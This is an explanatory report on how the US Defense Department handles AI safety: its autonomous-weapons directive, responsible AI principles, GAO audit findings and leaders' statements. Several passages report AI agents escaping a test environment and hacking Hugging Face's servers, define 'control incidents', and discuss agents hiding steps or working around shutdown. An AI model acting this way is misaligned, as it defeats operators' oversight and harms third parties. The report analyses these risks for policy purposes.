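# Is the US Department of Defense engaged in the debate on AI safety and risk, or does the technology sector drive it?

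## What would count as the Pentagon engaging with AI safety?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), or the Pentagon, is investing heavily in artificial intelligence (AI). The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related defence investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies, academics and campaign groups debate it publicly. The question is how far the department joins that debate or leaves it to them.

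Provisionally, the Pentagon is engaged, but unevenly, and the technology sector still sets most of the agenda. The department has worked for years on whether military AI does what commanders intend. It started later on the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, where its most visible work runs through one agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), and mainly concerns hacking. AI companies build those models and are often the first to report what they can do. This answer could change because much of the relevant work is secret and the offices that do it took on new names and duties during 2026.

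### Two different concerns

One concern is that military AI should work reliably under human command. Suppose a program for sorting drone footage labels a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher because its training images included few lorries of that type. An officer with a minute to decide trusts the label and approves a strike. The software is still under human control, but it has made an error that the people using it missed. The usual remedy is test and evaluation, the trials and analysis the military uses to decide whether a system works as intended and is fit to field. Trained operators and clear responsibility for each decision also matter. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for its principles and procedures for lawful, reliable and governable military AI.

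The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 presidential memorandum states this aim: the systems the military fields should be "robust, steerable, controllable". The worry has some basis in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on six of the ten said their teams had found risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

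The other concern is frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from frontier AI through misuse, accident or loss of control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, nearly all of which private companies build. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, a developer might test the hacking skill of an AI agent, a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own, in an isolated computer environment, and the agent might find a gap, reach the internet and break into another company's servers. Such an agent is dangerous because it is good at its task. OpenAI's agents did much the same to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, within weeks of such breaches,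 the White House settled a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking ability.

In October 2026 the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling events of this kind, which they call control incidents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. It also excludes the mislabelled lorry, because the program stayed within its limits. An escape from a test environment could qualify even if it harmed nobody.

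The two concerns overlap when the military puts frontier models into its own systems. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes one Pentagon project, Agent Network, that aims to embed AI agents in command-and-control software. An agent that ignored its limits in that software would be both an unreliable military system and a loss of control. A department that cared only about reliability would still have reason to study such behaviour in the models it buys, but much less reason to care what an unreleased model does inside a company's data centre, where some of the gravest scenarios begin. Some of those scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

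"AI security" is easily confused with both but is a separate matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. Protecting a model from theft makes it less likely that thieves will misuse it, but does not stop the model itself from misbehaving.

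Official vocabulary can also mislead. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers and companies normally reserve that phrase for hypothetical systems beyond human level (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). A Pentagon press release about super intelligence may therefore describe an ordinary data platform. The administration also calls the department the Department of War, a secondary title that only Congress can make formal.

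### Who does what in the defence establishment

The defence establishment consists of the department, the armed services, and the agencies and laboratories under them. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, heads it and sets its priorities. In January 2026 he announced a team to clear obstacles to AI, with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Congress sets the statutory requirements and directs the department each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

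Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is also the Department of War's chief technology officer. The department's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places several organisations under him, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption and houses the Responsible AI Division. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but most documents about its work use the older name.

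The CDAO has moved down the hierarchy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021 and had it report directly to her. Her successor, Steve Feinberg, put it under research and engineering in August 2025, a move that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. But Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy, told Federal News Network that the change had made AI more prominent and freed his staff to work faster.

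That argument is about rank and speed, but the change in responsibilities may matter more for safety. The Department of Defense's 2022 *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* gave the Under Secretary the lead on AI policy for research and early prototypes, and the CDAO the lead on adoption. One official now oversees both, along with the division that promotes responsible AI.

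The NSA is the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026 it has had the most prominent public role of any defence body in frontier AI. Under Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmarking process that measures their advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, but sharing an unreleased model is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

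The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the armed services, advise the president and the Secretary but do not command forces in the field. The services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip those forces, and develop and buy many of the systems that contain AI. Part of that work may soon move to an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He told its planners to work with Congress and the Joint Staff. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners aim for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that the Secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress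 does not pass legislation.

Two bodies often mentioned alongside the department are not part of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in the "super intelligence" renaming) belongs to NIST in the Commerce Department and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and its head answers to the president rather than to the Secretary of Defense.

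### Four tests of engagement

The department's statements are the easiest evidence to find and to produce. A formal directive, which binds many people, carries more weight than a non-binding speech. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, drew this distinction for the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, which are based on a memo rather than a department instruction. The subject of a statement also matters. When the White House calls for "controllable" systems, it means the ones the military fields, so the word doesn't show whether it thinks a company's next model could escape its developer's control.

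Staff and money are a better guide. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. This is only rough evidence of neglect, even beside a $58.5 billion budget request, because the request covers AI-related investment of every kind, some of which may pay for testing, and engineers in the services can do safety work outside the division.

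Another sign of engagement is whether the department runs its own experiments, since these let it contradict the companies instead of only reading their safety reports. The NSA's benchmarking should therefore count for a good deal. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Her objection affects how far to trust the results, but the benchmarking still counts as engagement. A larger limit is that the tests are narrow, because under Trump's order they cover whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities. Testing whether the same model respects its operator's limits takes a different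 experiment, and a model could look harmless in one and alarming in the other.

The most demanding test is what the department gives up for safety. It might delay a weapon, turn down a capable model or accept a contract term that restricts its own freedom. Reliability often requires no such sacrifice. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. If he is right, a general who cared only about winning would still want much of it. Good results on the other tests might therefore show only ordinary military prudence, and a sacrifice made for safety is stronger evidence of engagement.

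Hegseth's public position suggests he is unwilling to accept such trade-offs. In the January speech, he listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department would treat barriers as "operational risks", the Department of War reported. That could mean faster trials with the same standards or fewer trials, and only the requirements his team waived would show which.

### Who drives the debate

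The Pentagon can engage with AI safety without leading the debate. Leadership depends on who raises an issue first and whose evidence others rely on, and these can be different parties. In December 2026, for example, AI companies disclosed that their models had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director assessed the findings with the companies and announced that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. On the public record, the companies raised the issue. The government issued the reassurance, but it rested on joint work, and outsiders could hardly check it because the agencies did not name the affected systems.

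Joint publications need similarly careful interpretation. The NSA helped to write the October practices on control incidents, but the document also drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and members of a NIST consortium gave feedback. The NSA's involvement is good evidence that a defence agency takes loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that it leads on the subject.

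### Two limits on any answer

The Pentagon can be engaged in the debate on AI safety even if the technology sector drives it. For example, if a company discovers a danger and the Pentagon responds with money, tests and rules, the department is fully engaged, though the company drove the debate. The balance can also differ by subject, because an army has long experience of deciding whether a weapon is fit to use, while the developer of a new model has the first chance to see what it does.

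The other limit is secrecy. The NSA's benchmarks are classified. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director discussed the programme without naming the participating companies. Even routine facts have become harder to find. Vincent reported that by late November the CDAO's redesigned website listed only two of the office's leaders, and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command software.

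A lack of public evidence does not prove that the department is inactive, or that it is doing impressive work in secret. How much the lack of evidence means depends on what the department would normally publish. GAO auditors can examine staffing in the Responsible AI Division, so a vacancy there probably does not conceal secret work. But the public might have heard nothing if the NSA had spent a year studying how frontier models evade their controls.

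## What rules for safe military AI has the Pentagon written, and does it follow them?

The Pentagon has published most of its main rules for military AI, so outsiders can check whether it follows them more easily than they can judge its secret research. The oldest dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. The rules set a demanding standard for ensuring that weapons do what commanders intend, but the department has finished only part of its plan for meeting that standard, and the rules cover few of the risks of frontier AI.

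### Autonomy in weapons

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012 and Hicks revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any enemy radar it detects fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose, engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

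The directive bans neither, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, notes that this falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that a person need not control the weapon by hand. A commander who decides where and when to send the radar-hunting drone might therefore meet the standard even if nobody approves each attack.

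A practical argument for this flexibility is that sailors facing a salvo of missiles have no time to approve each interception, and requiring them to do so might get them killed. But a standard with no minimum is hard to violate, so the directive's testing and review requirements, which a weapon can fail, probably matter more.

A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. If the system changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

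Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

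The label a weapon gets therefore matters, because a developer who calls a borderline weapon semi-autonomous avoids the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers avoid it this way, or whether the reviewers ever reject a weapon.

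### Five principles from an outside panel

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most military AI, because it applies only to weapons. In 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, to propose ethical principles for all military AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, and its members included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Milo Medin, a Google vice president. Thousands of Google employees had just protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had decided not to renew the contract.

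The board consulted for about 15 months, held public sessions at universities and approved its draft in October 2019. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
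- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources and design are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers design AI to fulfil its intended function and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

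The department edited the board's draft before adopting it. The board's version of the governable principle called for "human or automated" disengagement and named escalatory behaviour as a reason to use it. The final version omits both phrases. The board's wording was better suited to fast autonomous systems, because an automatic cut-off is useful when events move faster than an operator can react. The final text does not forbid one, however.

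The board also recommended an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness. People from the technology industry were therefore pressing the Pentagon on AI safety before most of the public had used a large language model, but the Pentagon had invited them to. It is hard to say that either side drove the other in this early work.

The principles began as a memorandum, but the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them. The directive sets no equivalent requirement for other AI, such as a supply-forecasting tool.

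### The tenets and the plan to carry them out

A principle such as "traceable" does not tell a programme manager what to do on Monday morning. In May 2021 Hicks issued six tenets to turn the principles into management tasks. They cover:

- governance and oversight;
- the trust of the troops who use AI, through training, testing and monitoring;
- safeguards throughout the development and purchase of a system;
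- the formal process in which the military sets requirements for new equipment;
- cooperation with industry, academics and allies;
- a workforce that understands responsible AI.

Hicks assigned the first steps to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor. MeriTalk reported that the center was to set up a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of similar rank, who would write a detailed plan. The center also asked experts and organisations outside the department for tools and services to help put the tenets into practice, according to a CDAO fact sheet (2022).

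The Department of Defense published its plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022. It assigns each of its 64 lines of effort to an office. The CDAO writes guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work and find the people and money for it. They had to appoint responsible AI leads, who would report progress and obstacles to the working council. The council was to adopt a charter.

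The Pathway presents responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. It argues that troops hesitate to use software they do not trust, so evidence that a system works speeds up adoption. This argument has probably helped the programme survive under leaders who put speed first. It also makes the programme vulnerable, because the plan gives a leader who believes that testing slows adoption no other reason to fund it.

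### Nuclear launch

The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

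Of all the Pentagon's AI rules, this rule deals most directly with catastrophe. Because it includes the word "informing", it covers the warnings and analysis that reach the president as well as the launch order. But it does not bar AI from that work. A model might combine satellite and radar reports and wrongly conclude that missiles are on their way. Officers would then read its summary and brief the president, who would have only minutes to decide. A human would be involved at every step, which arguably satisfies the policy, but the error would still reach the president. The officers could catch it only if they had other evidence and time to look at it.

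The policy is also a declaration by one administration, and a later one can drop it. Two years after the review, the Biden administration repeated the prohibition in rules for all national security agencies, but those rules lasted a much shorter time.

### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 addressed the risks of frontier models more directly than anything the Pentagon had written for itself. It made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the government's main contact for voluntary tests of companies' unreleased models. It also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy to do similar work on nuclear and radiological threats.

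A companion framework governed agencies' own use of AI. It prohibited some uses, including any that would take the human out of the nuclear decisions covered by the 2022 review. "High-impact" uses, such as malicious software that could rewrite its own code or spread without a person overseeing it, needed risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight. The Pentagon's own weapons rule, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover such software because it exempts cyber capabilities.

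*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported that President Trump replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, NSPM-11, revoked certain Biden-era restrictions and directed agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026). Tests of unreleased models did not end with the repeal, because Trump had given the NSA its benchmarking role three days earlier. The lists of prohibited and high-impact uses are a clearer loss, but some of their content may return. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also orders new policy on AI governance.

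### What is in force now

| Rule | Form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Binding directive | In force; Trump has ordered an update |
| Five ethical principles (2020) | Secretary's memorandum | In force |
| Six tenets (2021) | Deputy Secretary's memorandum | In force |
| Implementation Pathway (2022) | Plan with assigned tasks | In force, partly complete |
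| Human role in nuclear decisions (2022) | Declared policy | No known reversal |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | Presidential memorandum | Rescinded June 2026 |

Most of the older rules have thus outlasted the change of administration, but their meaning has begun to shift. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. Advisers to contractors, writing on Mondaq, think the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. That is speculation until a new text appears, and an annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly.

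The military's targeting doctrine is a better guide to where policy is heading. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg's reporters later read it. A human now starts each action, but the new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns against relying too heavily on AI, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

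Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be true now, but Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee it, and the new doctrine anticipates a time when it will no longer be true.

"Responsible AI" has acquired another meaning. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the January 2026 AI strategy made clear that responsible AI means using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Officials could comply with this addition without testing anything, because it concerns who may limit a system's use rather than whether the system works and whether people can stop it, as the 2020 principles do.

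### What the auditors found

The GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten AI projects, each from a different part of the department. The department had reported 378 projects in all by February 2026. The auditors also checked progress on the Pathway and interviewed CDAO officials.

Military Times reported that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (45%) were incomplete as of April 2026, almost four years after the department adopted the plan. The figure is a crude measure because it counts appointing a coordinator the same as building a difficult testing tool. Still, the department chose the tasks itself and named the offices that would do them.

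The working council's record is harder to excuse, because it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that the Responsible AI Division had been busy with guidance on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and with risk-management resources for the whole government. Both are safety work of a kind, and a National Cryptologic Foundation biography of the division's chief, Matthew Kuan Johnson, credits his staff with issuing the department's policy on generative AI. Seven of the division's ten posts were still vacant in February 2026, and it seems to have been too small to write rules for generative AI while looking after the older rules.

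Officials in four of the ten components told the GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) gives inconsistent interpretations of the responsible AI guidance as an example of a problem that a working council should resolve. When the GAO reported, the council still had no charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet, although the Pathway had called for one in 2022.

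Most respondents said their projects had taken at least initial steps towards oversight and following the tenets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reported. In military purchasing, however, "requirements" are the written statement of what a system must do, so a project can lack alignment on paper and still have good engineers who test it well. Some of the ten projects were also at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might not exist yet. But a team that leaves monitoring until after deployment may have neither the money nor the access to the system's data that it needs.

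The survey is good evidence that these failings exist in real projects, some of them involving weapons, but it cannot show how common they are. The GAO selected the ten projects, which make up less than 3% of the 378. Even in a random sample of ten, finding four that fell short would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval). The answers also came from officials describing their own work, who may have been generous to themselves or unsure what the tenets required. The figures for the Pathway, the council and the staff have no sampling problem, because they describe the whole programme.

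The department agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to hold against it. The CDAO officials' doubt that they would fill the vacancies is more serious. The GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations that are still open, including one to decide who will identify its AI workforce and by when.

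The delays began before Hegseth took office, so his impatience with procedure can't explain all of this. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, while Biden was president. A DoD Inspector General evaluation that year found that the CDAO was still developing its AI policy and a plan to implement the department's 2023 AI strategy. The department does respond to some auditors. The GAO considers that the 2023 strategy met one of its earlier recommendations, because it included the principles of the GAO's framework for accountable AI. Under both administrations, the Pentagon has been better at writing rules than at paying people to apply them.

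### How far the rules reach frontier risk

The principles suit an image classifier because it has one job, and testers can show it thousands of pictures of lorries and missile launchers and count the mistakes. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which the department might license for staff to summarise reports and write software, and which one unit might turn into an agent that plans supply deliveries. Directive 3000.09 would apply only if someone built the model into a weapon. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent for hacking enemy networks.

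The reliable principle applies, but it calls for tests within "explicit, well-defined uses". Defining the supply agent's job and limiting which systems it can reach is a real safeguard, but the department cannot list in advance every step the agent might choose on the way to its goal. A test of whether deliveries arrive on time will not show what the agent does when an access restriction stands in its way. If fifty projects share one model, they may also share its faults, and fifty separate reviews of narrow uses could miss a fault that a thorough examination of the model would find.

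Of the five principles, "governable" comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it calls for systems that people can shut down. It assumes that operators will notice unintended behaviour and that the shutdown will work. Those assumptions are reasonable for a targeting program, but less so for an agent that can reach other computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The department could extend the principle to such cases by requiring testers to check whether an agent conceals its actions or works around a shutdown, which the present wording does not require.

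NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on. The aim is understandable, because a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would have power over the people fighting it. But a developer is often the first to learn that its model has a dangerous flaw. If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the military needs a way to receive the developer's warning and act on it quickly.

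A newer rule is better suited to general-purpose models. A software instruction from the department's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and test it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so they can trace the affected software if a model later proves faulty.

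This approach does not depend on the model being well behaved, because the reviewer has the same chance of finding a flaw whether the model introduced it by mistake or in pursuit of its own aim. That chance will fall if models produce code faster than people can read it. The instruction covers only software development, so it does not apply to the supply agent's orders and messages.

All of these rules apply only to AI that the department builds, buys or uses. They do not cover more capable models that developers have not yet released, or criminals who use commercial models to design weapons. National Security Memorandum 25 addressed both cases, though only through voluntary tests. Since its repeal, the defence establishment's main formal link to unreleased models has been the NSA's benchmarking of cyber capabilities. The department may soon have a more suitable rule for the models it buys,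 because Congress has required it to develop a framework for assessing them.

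## What have the Pentagon's leaders said about the risks of frontier AI?

The Pentagon's leaders talk about frontier AI mainly as a race with China. They accept that hackers and hostile states could misuse powerful models, and expect AI companies to do much of the work of preventing it. Under Presidents Biden and Trump, senior officials have rejected proposals to slow down.

### The 2023 request for a pause

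In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. At an intelligence conference that May, John Sherman, then the Department of Defense's chief information officer, said that some people advocated "taking a knee for six months", but that the answer from the department and the intelligence community was no. He argued that a pause risked ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia, and that the United States could develop the technology responsibly without one (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

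Sherman was answering a broader proposal than the letter made. The signatories wanted to halt one kind of training run, which only a few companies could afford, and wrote that they were not asking for a general pause in AI development. The department had at least 685 AI projects in early 2021, for tasks such as targeting and maintenance, and the proposed pause would probably have affected almost none of them. But Sherman's worry about China does apply to the letter's proposal, because the signatories wanted every key developer to take part and had no way to make Chinese developers join.

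### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Hegseth went well beyond refusing a pause. On 9 January 2026 he signed a six-page strategy in which the Department of War (2026) committed itself to becoming an "AI-first" force. He told offices to imagine how they would have designed their work if current AI had existed at the time, and then to redesign it that way. Several of his orders came with deadlines or penalties:

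- Seven "pace-setting projects" had to show progress to senior officials every month, with a first demonstration by their intended users within six months. One is Agent Network, which covers everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million staff.
- Each service, combatant command and agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow these.
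- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The CDAO must also measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. A critic in Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, objected that the department would judge success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. The objection is slightly unfair, because a tool that fails often should score badly on mission impact. But a system with a rare but serious fault could score well every month until the fault appeared.

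In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a model pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was accepting that the military would field models that might not do what commanders want. But the surrounding sentences concern cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant only that offices need not all agree before they act.

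On either reading, he did not say how large he thinks the two risks are or when imperfect alignment would become unacceptable. A commander might sensibly tolerate a chatbot that sometimes misfiles a travel claim but refuse an agent that sometimes ignores orders while planning a strike, and the sentence does not distinguish between the two.

Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers must be removed, both in the strategy and in his January speech. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and in the speech he extended the wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress", the Department of War reported. The strategy still calls for trials, in the form of continuous experiments in which operators try a tool, report back within days and receive an improved version. Software companies work this way. The method finds common faults quickly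 but is worse at finding rare ones, or ones that operators cannot see, such as an agent hiding one of its steps.

The 30-day target makes careful testing even harder. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when developers put a new model into a weapon, but the directive is policy rather than statute, so the board that Hegseth set up to remove barriers may have the power to waive it.

The strategy's public text does not contain the word "safety". Hegseth gave no instructions for dealing with an agent that escapes its operator's control, although two of the seven projects are meant to spread agents through the department. These omissions are limited evidence, because a strategy need not repeat rules already in force and a classified annex covers further initiatives. But Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the department may set aside older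 guidance on responsible AI where it conflicts with the demand for speed.

Five months later, Trump's June directives were more cautious. The presidential memorandum still calls for faster adoption but also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails. A president's memorandum outranks a secretary's, so the testing requirement should prevail where the two conflict.

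### Emil Michael on "cyber weapons" and the "doom loop"

Michael, the department's chief technology officer, supported the January strategy, saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). He has also described some dangers of frontier models in specific terms.

He told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, which means training a cheap copy on a model's answers. He said they removed the guardrails, and that people could then use the copies for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. "So the threat is real," he said, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

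In June he expressed concern about "cyber weapons" that American companies were releasing. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported his view that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons.

The defence establishment also wants that potential for itself. The NSA has been testing Mythos for both defence and attack, including against networks in China and Russia, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on New York Times reporting. A recently departed senior official said that stopping Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

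Michael was much more dismissive in September 2026, after the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon wrote that AI insiders believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, adds that he thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

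Michael's May and September remarks are compatible if he believes that people will misuse AI but doubts that AI will escape human control. Coxon had warned of systems that could "hack anything", which is close to Michael's own worry about Mythos, but also of systems that would acquire power and resources. Michael's remark about a doom loop explains why such a warning might spread, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

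### The September 2026 calls to slow down

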